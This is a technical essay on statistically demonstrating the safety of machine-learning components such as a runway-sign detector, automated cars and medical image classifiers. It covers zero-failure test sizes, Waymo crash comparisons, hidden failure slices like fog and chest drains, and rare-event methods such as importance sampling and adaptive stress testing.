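A developer who tests 20 versions can correct for the repeated attempts by dividing the permitted 5% by 20 and requiring each version to pass at the stricter level. This raises the number of encounters needed from 14,978 to about 30,000, a reasonable increase for 20 attempts. But the correction only works if the developer settles on all 20 versions before seeing any results. A developer who studies the missed signs, collects similar ones and retrains has fitted the network to the test, and the number of versions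 doesn't measure how much. This is why assessors want fresh cases for the final test.

### Wrong labels

Testers compare a system's output with a reference answer, or label, that usually comes from people. A few wrong labels hardly matter when the limit on the error rate is 10%, but they can change whether a system passes when the limit is 0.02%. Suppose annotators mark a no-entry sign where there is none in one of every 1,000 encounters. A perfect detector would then appear to miss about 15 signs in 14,978 encounters and would fail the test.

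Checking every apparent miss by hand and removing the false ones corrects only the errors that count against the detector. It doesn't find signs so dirty that both the annotator and the network overlook them, and encounters with those signs are never counted as demands. If 30 of 15,010 real encounters involved such signs, the testers would record no misses in the other 14,980, and the detector would pass with a true miss rate of 0.002, ten times the limit. This is plausible because people and networks probably find many of the same signs difficult. The airport's own survey of sign positions would be a better reference than what an annotator sees in the images. In medicine, a biopsy or a later diagnosis can serve as the reference, although not every patient has one.

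### The limit of proof by testing

Testing becomes impractical when the permitted failure rate is low enough, even if the system never fails. For failures that could destroy a large aircraft, the usual objective is one per billion flight hours. Under the zero-failure rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years.

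Two papers from 1993 set out this problem for ordinary software. One of them, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considers an assessor who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure. The chance that it survives another 1,000 hours is about even. Failure-free running thus supports predictions over roughly the period already observed, and a claim about a billion hours would need other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a careful development process or good experience with similar programs could provide enough.

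In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined ways to avoid this much testing. One is to run several separately written programs and combine their outputs by vote, which would make joint failures extremely rare if the programs failed independently. But showing that they do would require measuring the rate of joint failures, which takes as much testing as the original claim. A developer who multiplies the failure rates of two neural networks in a fault tree faces the same problem, especially if both were trained on similar data.

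The sign detector in Pai's example doesn't need a large amount of test data because its failure is classed as minor, but a version that supported taxiing without a pilot would. Testers can reduce the amount needed by including difficult situations more often than they occur in service and correcting the results for the difference, but they then have to defend the correction.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't establish safety before the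 cars go on sale.

### What driverless cars have shown so far

Ten years later, Waymo's robotaxi fleet has nearly reached the first of these distances. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in several American cities up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, it reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% reduction corresponds to about three crashes, compared with 58 at the human rate. An exact Poisson interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between 85% and 99% if the figure of 58 is right.

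*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provides an independent check over a shorter distance. It compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas. Automated-car operators have had to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, counting doubtful cases as yes. The table shows Waymo's crash rate divided by the human rate, so a ratio below 1 means Waymo had the lower rate.

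| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Waymo hits the car ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Pedestrian involved | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Motorcyclist involved | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06–2.81 |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | none given |

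The first three intervals lie well below 1. Two crashes are enough data for the third comparison because human drivers would have had about 22. The intervals for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all include 1, so Waymo could be either better or worse than human drivers in these cases. For fatal crashes, the zero-failure rule gives an upper bound of 0.06 per million miles, which is 2.7 times the human rate in the study.

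Waymo's longer record helps with some of these. It lists 7 injury crashes with pedestrians against 93 expected from the human benchmark, 9 with cyclists against 65, and 8 with motorcyclists against 43. Waymo reports all three differences as statistically significant. The difference is still inconclusive for head-on crashes that set off an airbag, with 9 against an expected 13. Waymo says it has too few miles to publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes. At the human rate found by Teoh and colleagues, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes, so only a count of zero or one would be clearly lower. A fleet that was twice as safe would have only a 20% chance of a count that low.

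The choice of benchmark can matter more than the sampling error. For San Francisco, Waymo compares its cars with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo raises its figure to account for unreported injuries and weights it towards the streets where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the whole urban area. Both choices are defensible, and both comparisons favour Waymo. But the confidence intervals only reflect random variation in the number of crashes, so a reader who relies on them alone will underestimate the uncertainty.

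Waymo's figures also combine every software release since the service began. Separating the releases would leave too few crashes for each, so the figures are better evidence about the fleet's history than about the software that drives the cars today. Both comparisons also use ordinary human driving, including drunk and distracted driving, as the standard. Teoh and colleagues warn that beating this standard doesn't make a car safe. Waymo likewise addresses whether its cars are "safe enough" in the safety case it prepares before each release, not in this comparison.

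Other operators publish little or no mileage, so researchers can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (October 2026) covers all companies reporting to the American regulator, but compares only the mix of crash types. It can show that a type of crash makes up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes, but not how often either kind of driver crashes.

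### Evidence from before the test

Assessors usually know something about a system before its final test. They may have simulation results, development records and evidence from earlier versions in service. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the test results, but it normally requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify a prior in that much detail.

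Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed for safety-critical software in 2011, asks for less. In a simple version, the assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some good value *g*. The method then considers every prior that agrees with this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. That prior assumes that a good system fails at exactly the rate *g* and that a bad one is only just above the limit *b*, where it is hardest to tell apart from a good one. After *n* demands without a failure, the probability that the system meets the limit is then at least

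$$\frac{\theta\,(1-g)^n}{\theta\,(1-g)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-b)^n}$$

For the sign detector, let *b* be 0.0002 and *g* a tenth of that. The number of encounters needed to reach a probability of 95% depends on the starting belief:

| Prior probability that the detector is good | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 16,400 |
| 80% | about 8,700 |
| 90% | about 4,200 |
| 95% | none |

Critics object that the prior largely determines the result, and the table supports their objection. An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs 4,200 encounters to reach 95%. One who starts at 50% and sees the same test results reaches only 68%. The method is conservative only in how it fills in the parts of the prior that the assessor didn't specify, so it doesn't correct an overconfident starting belief. It also makes the same assumptions as the zero-failure rule, including that demands are independent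 and that the software doesn't change.

Defenders of this method can reply that every certification decision relies on judgement about the developer and the design, and that the method at least quantifies that judgement. That is a good reason to do the calculation, but not to accept its result as proof. An assessor asked to approve the detector after 4,200 encounters knows that the claim depends on the 90%, and can ask the developer what evidence supports that figure.

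## Finding the weak situations behind an average

A test with 14,978 encounters and no missed signs shows that the sign detector's average miss rate is below 0.02%. But if one encounter in 1,000 takes place in fog at dawn, the test included only about 15 such encounters, and 15 successes are compatible with a miss rate of up to 18% in that condition. To find conditions where the detector performs poorly, testers divide the results into slices, subsets of test cases that share a condition.

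### Fog at dawn in a set of driving images

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) trained the object detector YOLOv12 on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images labelled by weather and time of day. The detector found 16,101 of the 24,650 people in the validation images. The table shows recall overall and for three of the slices, with 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

| Slice | People found | Recall | 95% interval |
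|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 of 24,650 | 65.3% | 65–66% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 of 4,242 | 65.0% | 64–66% |
| Rain, night | 218 of 375 | 58.1% | 53–63% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 22.7% | 8–45% |

The detector missed more than three quarters of the people in fog at dawn or dusk, but removing all 22 of them from the data raises overall recall only from 0.6532 to 0.6536. In general, if a slice makes up a share *w* of the cases and has recall *r*, while overall recall is *R*, removing the slice changes the overall figure by

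$$\frac{w}{1-w}\,(R - r)$$

Here *w* is 0.0009 and the difference in recall is 0.43, so the fog changes the overall figure by only 0.0004. Random variation alone could move that figure by about 0.006 in either direction, so the effect of the fog would be impossible to notice. Even if the detector had missed all 22 people, the overall figure would have been only 0.0002 lower.

With so few people, the recall in fog is very uncertain, but the entire exact binomial interval, from 7.8% to 45.4%, lies well below the overall recall. Herd and colleagues understate the problem by putting this slice among those where recall seems adequate and only the uncertainty is high. If the true recall in fog were 65.3% and the detections were independent, the detector would find five or fewer of 22 people only about once in 18,000 tests.

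Several of the 22 people may appear in the same image, so the detections may not be independent. In the extreme case, the detector could have found all five people in one image and nobody in four others. That would amount to one success in five images, with an interval from 0.5% to 72%, which includes the overall recall.

### How CUBICS updates each situation

CUBICS divides the ODD into situations, such as each combination of weather and time of day, and keeps separate counts for each. If the detector has *r* successes and *s* failures in a situation, its estimated recall there is

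$$\frac{r + aW}{r + s + W}$$

where *a* is the recall that the assessor expected beforehand and *W* is the weight of that expectation, measured in cases. Herd and colleagues use *a* = 0.5 and *W* = 2, so the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk is (5 + 1) / (22 + 2), or 25%. They also report an uncertainty of *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*), which is 0.083 for the fog and 0.0005 for clear days. This is ordinary Bayesian updating in the notation of subjective logic, which keeps belief and uncertainty apart. Fraunhofer IKS applies the same notation to the construction-sign network and lowers its measured recall of 98% to a cautious 96%.

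A vehicle in service may be unable to identify its situation with certainty. When that happens, CUBICS divides each result among the possible situations. If the vehicle assigns a probability of 80% to fog and 20% to clear weather, a missed person adds 0.8 failures to the count for fog and 0.2 to the count for clear weather. In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 results, the estimates approached the true failure rates that Herd and colleagues had set. The simulation didn't test dividing results among situations, because the system's situation was never uncertain.

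Dividing the results also introduces an error that more data will not remove. For example, a detector might find 25% of people in fog and 65% in clear weather. If each image the vehicle judges "80% fog" has an 80% chance of showing fog, the estimate for fog will settle at 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 65%, or 33%, instead of the true 25%.

Wrong labels can distort results more, especially for a small slice. Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day results into other slices, and the estimates for fog rose visibly after even small transfers. The slice for fog at dawn or dusk contains only 22 people. If annotators put just 1% of the people seen on clear days into it, it gains about 42 more, and its measured recall rises from 23% to about 51%. By Herd and colleagues' formula, the uncertainty for fog would also fall from 0.083 to 0.030, because the slice appears to contain more data. This conflicts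 with their conclusion that mislabelling mainly blurs the differences between situations and does not create false precision.

The prior affects the estimate most where data are scarcest. For fog at dawn or dusk, changing the prior's expected recall from 10% to 90% moves the estimate from 22% to 28%. The test set contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS estimates a recall of 33% from this miss, and the same change of prior would move that estimate from 7% to 60%. Nearly all of the 33% comes from the prior, although Herd and colleagues present it as better than a brittle estimate of zero. An assessor would learn more from the exact interval, which runs from 0 to 97.5%.

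CUBICS can also combine the situations into one figure, weighted by how often each occurs. For people, this gives the same 65.3% as before with 21 times the uncertainty, which is still less than 0.002. The wider margin reflects the uncertainty better, but the combined figure, like the simple average, doesn't show the weak performance in fog.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Medical researchers met the same problem earlier, in data where nobody had recorded the condition that mattered. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The paper uses "hidden stratification" to mean unrecognised subsets of the data that affect how a model performs.

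A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. The team then labelled by hand which test cases had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. Its precision was 90% with a drain and 60% without. The network had apparently learned to look for the drain. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test had one, the overall result mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. The network did worse on untreated patients, who most need detection because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

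More recent models still have this weakness. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) tested eight large pretrained image models, six of them medical. The best reached an AUC of 0.964 for pneumothorax. For small pneumothoraces with a chest tube, two of the models had a recall of about 96%. Without a tube, all eight did no better than guessing when the researchers trained only a final layer on top of them. Retraining the whole model helped, but the highest recall was still only 72%.

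In the study's data, tubes appear in 1,753 of the 2,379 images with a pneumothorax and in 266 of the 2,379 without. A model that reported a pneumothorax for every image with a tube, and for no others, would be right in 81% of the images but would miss every pneumothorax in the images without one.

Models that answer questions about images can also fail on a single diagnosis. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five open models about seven kinds of finding on chest X-rays. Two, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, recognised none of the 432 pneumothoraces in one collection and none of the 432 in a second, where radiologists had outlined them by hand. Both models explained their wrong answers in fluent medical language.

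The paper's title doesn't fit these two models well, because their overall accuracy was only 53% and 52% on a test where guessing gives 50%. An assessor would have rejected them on the average alone. Google's MedGemma is a better example, because it had the highest accuracy of the five, at 70%, but found only 38% of the pneumothoraces. For atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, it found 95% of cases but also reported the condition in 68% of the images without it. Neither study tested the largest commercial models, so these results don't show whether those models have the same gaps.

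### Choosing and measuring the slices

Testers can look for weak situations in four steps:

1. They take the first slices from the hazard analysis, before they see any results. For the runway-sign detector, these could include fog, low sun behind the sign, wet pavement at night and worn paint.
2. They run the detector on development data, group its errors and add any new condition that the errors share.
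3. They set a minimum for each slice.
4. They measure every slice on new test cases and report the worst one with its counts, its interval and the number of slices they examined.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a radiologist label types of hip fracture, and found that a network with an overall recall of 98.1% detected only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of femoral neck fractures. But this kind of labelling, like the hazard analysis, only covers conditions that somebody thought of. A specialist may not think to label chest drains, for example, and new treatments can make any list out of date.

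Recorded data can also point to the wrong cause. Earlier studies had found that networks detect pneumothorax less well in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that chest drains in the data were not equally common in men and women. When the researchers balanced the data for drains, the difference between the sexes was no longer statistically significant. A developer who collected more images of the disadvantaged sex without checking for drains could have left the cause in place.

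Clustering algorithms help with the second step. They group images that a neural network represents in similar ways, and testers inspect the groups with many errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the pneumothorax cases. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method separated the known subtypes poorly. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) found groups of chest X-rays on which accuracy was below 60%, compared with about 90% on most groups. Slices based on recorded patient data didn't reveal such weak groups.

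Clustering can also miss weak situations. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches a network to ignore differences between images that are irrelevant to its task, such as how a machine recorded them. If such a difference still causes errors, the network's internal representation may not separate the affected images. Testers can reduce this risk by clustering with a different network or by measuring properties of the images directly.

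It is also hard to know how much a search has missed. *CB-SLICE* (2026) scores search methods on data with known weak slices, for example by counting how many of the ten most typical images in a discovered slice belong to a known one. A good score shows that a method can recover slices of that kind, but *HiBug2* (2025) notes that a new system has no list of true weak slices to compare with. *HiBug2* also found that repairing one slice improved others that overlapped with it, so the number of weak slices is not the number of separate faults.

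The minimum recall for a rare slice can be much looser than the limit on the overall miss rate. If fog at dawn makes up one encounter in 1,000, a miss rate of 1% there adds 0.00001 to the overall miss rate, a twentieth of the sign detector's limit of 0.0002. A minimum recall of 99% in fog at dawn would therefore be compatible with the overall limit and would still rule out a detector that misses most signs in those conditions.

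### The cost of covering every combination

Six conditions with four values each, such as four levels of visibility and four of paint wear, make 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 encounters without a failure. Testing every combination this way would take about 1.2 million encounters, 82 times as many as it takes to show that the overall miss rate is below its limit of 0.0002.

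Some of these encounters would be very hard to find. If a worn sign in fog at dawn on a wet taxiway occurs once in 100,000 encounters, testers would have to record about 30 million encounters to collect 300 examples of this one.

Good detectors would fail this test too. A detector that misses 0.1% of signs in every combination has a tenth of the allowed miss rate, but it has a 26% chance of missing at least one sign in 300 encounters. It would therefore miss at least one sign in about 1,060 of the 4,096 combinations.

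Testers could instead require 300 encounters for each pair of values rather than for each full combination. There are only 240 pairs, and each encounter covers 15 of them, so about 5,000 or 6,000 well-chosen encounters could be enough. But some combinations of three conditions could be missing, as under EASA's rule on pairs. Herd and colleagues suggest models that share information between situations. A simple one could assume that each condition changes the odds of a miss by a fixed factor, whatever the other conditions are. It would have 19 unknown numbers instead of 4,096, but it would be wrong if fog and worn paint together are far worse than their separate effects suggest.

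Using the hazard analysis is a better way to limit the testing. Testers can examine a few dozen combinations where engineers have a physical reason to expect trouble, and check the rest only in broad groups.

### When the worst slice is only unlucky

Someone who examines many small slices will probably find one that looks bad, even if the detector performs equally well in all of them. If a detector misses 10% of signs in every situation and is tested on 100 slices of 20 encounters each, there is a 68% chance that it misses at least 6 of the 20 signs in some slice. The tester would then report a worst-slice recall of 70% or lower, although the true recall is 90% in every slice.

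*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that sampling error tends to inflate the usual summaries of differences between groups, including the gap between the best and the worst, and that small groups make the inflation larger. For the variance between groups, the excess is the average sampling variance, so testers can estimate it and subtract it. In the example with 20 encounters per slice, the measured recalls would have a standard deviation of about 6.7 percentage points even though the true recalls are identical. In a real data set on income, differences that had seemed statistically significant were no longer significant after such a correction. Lum and colleagues warn that a developer who tries to repair a difference that doesn't exist may make the model worse for everyone.

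The simplest protection is to find the weak slice in one set of data and measure it in another. A real weakness will show up again in the second set, which bad luck is unlikely to do. The fog slice in BDD100K passes a rougher check that accounts for the number of situations compared, which is 15 (five kinds of weather at three times of day). If recall were the same everywhere and the detections were independent, a result of five or fewer detections out of 22 would occur in at least one of the 15 situations less than once in 1,000 tests.

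If testers can't collect new data, they can calculate intervals that are valid for all slices at once. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, do this by resampling the test results thousands of times. For each sample, they scale every slice's deviation by the size of the slice and record the largest scaled deviation. The value that only 5% of the samples exceed sets the margin for every slice. The method works even for very large collections of overlapping slices, but the margins for small ones can be too wide to be useful.

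Cherian and Candès distinguish between certifying a slice as good enough and flagging it as weak. They consider a wrong certification the more serious mistake, so their certification method limits the chance of making even one. For flags, they limit only the expected share that are wrong, for example to 10%. A safety assessor can use the same distinction, since a false flag leads to some extra testing while a false certification puts a weak detector into service.

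A developer can also benefit from luck. Suppose the detector's true miss rate is exactly 1% in all 4,096 combinations, and the developer seeks certification only for those in which it missed no signs. With 300 encounters per combination, about 200 combinations would pass by chance, and the developer would present them as the conditions in which the detector works well. Limiting the chance of even one false pass to 5% would take about 1,130 encounters per combination. This correction isn't necessary if the detector has to pass in every combination, because a detector with even one bad combination then has at most a 5% chance of passing.

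### Weak groups that nobody named

Simultaneous intervals don't help with a condition that is missing from the list. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, propose estimating the worst performance in any group above a minimum size, without naming the group. The tester chooses a set of attributes *Z*, such as visibility, sun angle and airport, and a minimum share α of all cases. If μ(*Z*) is the expected error for cases with given attributes, the worst average error in any group of at least that size is

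$$W_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu(Z)-\eta,\;0)\big]\right\}$$

The best value of η is the error level that separates the worst share α of cases from the rest, so $W_\alpha$ is the average expected error among those worst cases. Like the CVaR, it is a tail average, but of expected errors for given attributes instead of individual errors. Testers can't observe the expected error μ(*Z*) directly, so they train a second model on part of the test data to predict the error from the attributes, apply it to the remaining data, and correct the result for the second model's inaccuracy.

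The detector in the earlier example errs in 0.1% of cases in clear weather and 30% in fog, and fog makes up 1% of cases. The worst group that makes up 5% of cases contains all of the fog and some clear weather, and its error is 6.1%, compared with an average of 0.4%. Li and colleagues also reverse the calculation and find the smallest share for which the worst error is still acceptable. If the tester accepts an error of up to 5%, that share is about 6%. Every group at least that large then meets the limit, including groups nobody thought of.

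Li and colleagues applied the method to models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. They chose a share of 5% because the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or older was that size. For all four models, the prediction error in the worst group of this size was up to six times the average. They also compared models that classify land use from satellite images with nearly the same average accuracy. One did better on the worst-group estimate, and it later proved more accurate on newer images, especially images of Africa.

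With this method, testers don't have to name every combination, but they still have to choose the attributes. If *Z* doesn't include chest drains or anything related to them, the second model can't predict the errors that their absence causes. Testers can include features of the image itself, though this makes the second model harder to train. The method also can't reliably estimate performance on very small groups, because the statistical error grows as α shrinks. Fog at dawn or dusk made up 0.09% of the people in BDD100K, so an estimate for groups of that size would depend on about 22 people. The worst group may also be a mixture of cases that no operator could recognise or avoid in practice.

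### An average or a floor

Once testers have found a weak slice, an assessor has to decide whether it matters. One view is that only the frequency-weighted average counts, because it determines how many failures will occur. The opposing view is that a system should reach a minimum, or floor, in every situation. The two views can favour different detectors. In this invented example, only version B meets a floor of 90% recall in every situation.

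| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate in clear weather | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate in fog | 30% | 10% |
| Misses per million encounters, 1% of them in fog | 3,990 | 4,960 |
| Misses per million encounters, 20% of them in fog | 60,800 | 23,200 |
| Harm per million encounters with 1% in fog, if a miss in fog counts ten times | 30,990 | 13,960 |

If 1% of encounters are in fog and every miss is equally harmful, version B causes 970 more misses per million encounters. Someone who insists on the floor accepts these extra misses in clear weather to get better results in fog. This is the strongest argument for the average, and reliability engineers have long weighted failures by expected use for the same reason. Herd and colleagues keep a frequency-weighted figure in CUBICS for a component's contribution to overall risk, and cite the software engineer John Musa's work on operational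 profiles.

Whether a detector meets a floor also depends on how testers divide the cases, while the average stays the same however they do it. If the slices are narrow enough, every imperfect detector fails, because a single missed sign can be its own slice with a recall of zero. A detector that fails in fog can still pass if testers count fog as part of a broad enough "bad weather" slice.

Some slices are also harder than others for any system. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) makes this point about groups of patients, and finds that no special training method consistently improved results for the worst-off group. Setting a minimum score for thick fog won't produce a better detector if no detector can reach that score.

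One reason to set a floor is that people don't all face the average mix of situations. At an airport with fog in 20% of encounters, version A misses more than twice as many signs as version B. High recall among patients with drains doesn't help a patient with an untreated pneumothorax. Li and colleagues connect their worst-group measure with the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. Someone who accepts that principle can prefer version B even knowing that it misses more signs in total.

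The frequencies are often uncertain as well. In the example, version B has the better average once fog makes up about 1.5% of encounters instead of 1%, and few developers know the share of a rare condition that precisely. A floor that limits the miss rate to 10% in every situation guarantees that the average won't exceed 10% either, whatever the frequencies are. This guarantee is weak, though, when the floor allows a much higher miss rate than the limit on the average does.

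Weighting misses by their harm lets an average account for severity, which is another common reason given for a floor. Pilots looking for signs themselves see less in fog, so a missed alert there is more likely to end in an incursion. If a miss in fog is ten times as harmful as other misses, the weighted average favours version B even without a floor.

Unequal exposure and uncertain frequencies are better reasons to set a floor, but neither justifies dropping the limit on the average. An assessor can require both, taking the average limit from the safety objective and setting a looser floor for each slice that the hazard analysis identifies. If a detector meets the average limit but not the floor in fog, the developer can exclude fog from the ODD. The aircraft then needs a reliable way to recognise fog, and the pilots need to know that the alert is off.

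## Estimating failures too rare to meet in ordinary tests

Slices help an assessor only when the test contains failures to sort. The limit for a sign detector on an aircraft without pilots might be one missed sign in a million encounters, and most affordable tests of a detector near that limit would contain no misses at all. If *p* is the failure probability and *n* the number of independent runs, the standard error of the measured rate, as a share of *p*, is

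$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{n\,p}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p}}$$

For an error of 10%, *np* has to be 100, so testers need about 100 failures. If one run in a million fails, that takes 100 million runs, or more than three years in a simulator at one second per run. The zero-failure rule needs only about three million runs, but it gives an upper bound instead of an estimate. Testers can get an estimate from far fewer runs if they make failures more common in the test than in service and know by how much.

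### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers draw dangerous cases more often than they occur and then reduce the weight of each one. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of case *x* in service and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. With *F*(*x*) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F(x_i)$$

A failure in a case that testers draw a thousand times too often therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure.

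Suppose a detector misses signs only when a worn sign, fog at dawn and a wet taxiway coincide. This combination occurs once in 100,000 encounters, and the detector then misses 10% of the signs, so its true miss rate is one in a million. Testers simulate 1,900 encounters and use the combination in half of them. They can expect about 95 misses, and they weight each by the combination's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, which is 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002. The estimated miss rate is then 95 × 0.00002 / 1,900, or one in a million, with a standard error of 10% of that. Plain sampling would need about 50,000 times as many runs for the same precision.

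The saving depends on knowing where the detector fails. Suppose it also misses 10% of signs that have a low sun directly behind them, which happens once in 10,000 encounters, so the true miss rate is 11 in a million. The testers don't know about the sun, so they draw the other half of their cases in natural proportions. About 99% of such tests will contain no miss caused by the sun, and the testers will still report one in a million with an error of 10%. In the remaining 1%, a single miss with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 0.001, roughly 100 times too high. Statisticians call the estimator unbiased because its average over all possible tests is correct, but almost every test gives an estimate that is 11 times too low, with a small reported error. If the testers excluded low sun, the average would be wrong too.

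Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) warn in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that importance sampling can underestimate a black-box system's failure rate without any diagnostic detecting the error. They train a neural network to identify which cases lead to failure, use it to design the sampling, and calculate bounds on the failure probability.

Long runs cause a further problem, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its steps. If each of 100 steps multiplies the weight by 0.7 or 1.3 with equal probability, a few runs have nearly all the weight, and 10,000 runs carry about as much information as two equally weighted ones. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) finds that existing methods don't scale to systems that make many decisions in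 a row. The paper's algorithm adapts the sampling to the system's current state, and it gave more accurate estimates than the older methods on four test systems.

When testers can do only a few runs, they can fit a fast statistical model to the results and apply importance sampling to that model, as *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) proposes. The model can still miss a small failure region between the tested inputs.

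### Splitting

Splitting, also called subset simulation, doesn't require testers to know in advance where failures occur. They need a measure of how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between a car and a pedestrian. They then set a series of levels, each closer to failure than the one before. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) writes the failure probability as a product of conditional probabilities:

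$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(\text{run reaches level } k \mid \text{run reached level } k-1)$$

If there are six levels, and a tenth of the runs that reach one level also reach the next, starting with a tenth of ordinary runs reaching the first, multiplying the six fractions gives one in a million. Testers start with ordinary runs, keep those that reach the first level, and make slightly altered copies of them to see how many reach the second. If all the runs were independent, 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 overall, would give a relative standard error of 10%.

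The copies resemble the runs they came from, so the real error is larger. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) notes that too few samples per level can make the estimate substantially wrong. Splitting also relies on near misses to find failures. If a planning program suddenly freezes, the car may crash without any earlier near miss, and testers who copy only the runs with near misses can overlook that failure.

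### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most probable way for the system to fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied it to a prototype of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A learning algorithm controls the random events in the simulator and earns a reward for causing a failure through probable events. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a failure of such a system as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The reward adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the individual steps, so the most likely path to failure has the highest total. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that the failures discovered by deep reinforcement learning were more probable than those discovered by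 an earlier search algorithm.

A system's failure rate is the total probability of all its failures, so it can be much higher than the probability of the most likely one. Suppose system A can fail in only one way, with a probability of one in ten million, while system B can fail in 10,000 ways, each with a probability of one in a billion. A search for the most likely failure would find a more likely one in A, but B fails 100 times as often. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) also separates searching for individual failures from estimating their total probability.

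A search that finds nothing doesn't give an upper bound either, because nobody drew the cases at random. Search results are still useful for repairing the system and designing a later test. In the sign example, a search might have revealed the problem with low sun, and the testers could then have included more low-sun encounters in their sample.

### Accelerated tests of automated cars

The best-known application of importance sampling to automated driving is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). The simulated traffic mostly behaves like recorded human traffic, but at selected moments a neural network raises the probability that a nearby vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The importance weight changes only at those moments, so it stays manageable over a long drive. To train the network, the researchers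 discarded all moments without imminent danger of a crash, or 99.8% of the time steps in the basic two-lane highway experiment.

| | Ordinary simulated traffic | Accelerated traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Crashes per million tests, before weighting | 0.158 | 3,210 |
| Tests needed for a margin of ±30% at 90% confidence | 190 million | 91,000 |

The accelerated traffic reduced the number of tests by a factor of about 2,100. Crashes were 20,000 times as frequent as in ordinary traffic, so each counted, on average, as 1/20,000 of a crash. After weighting, the estimates from both kinds of traffic agreed within the precision of the experiment. This check is direct, but 234 million ordinary tests at this rate produce only about 37 crashes. The ordinary result is therefore uncertain by about 27%, and the comparison couldn't detect a smaller bias.

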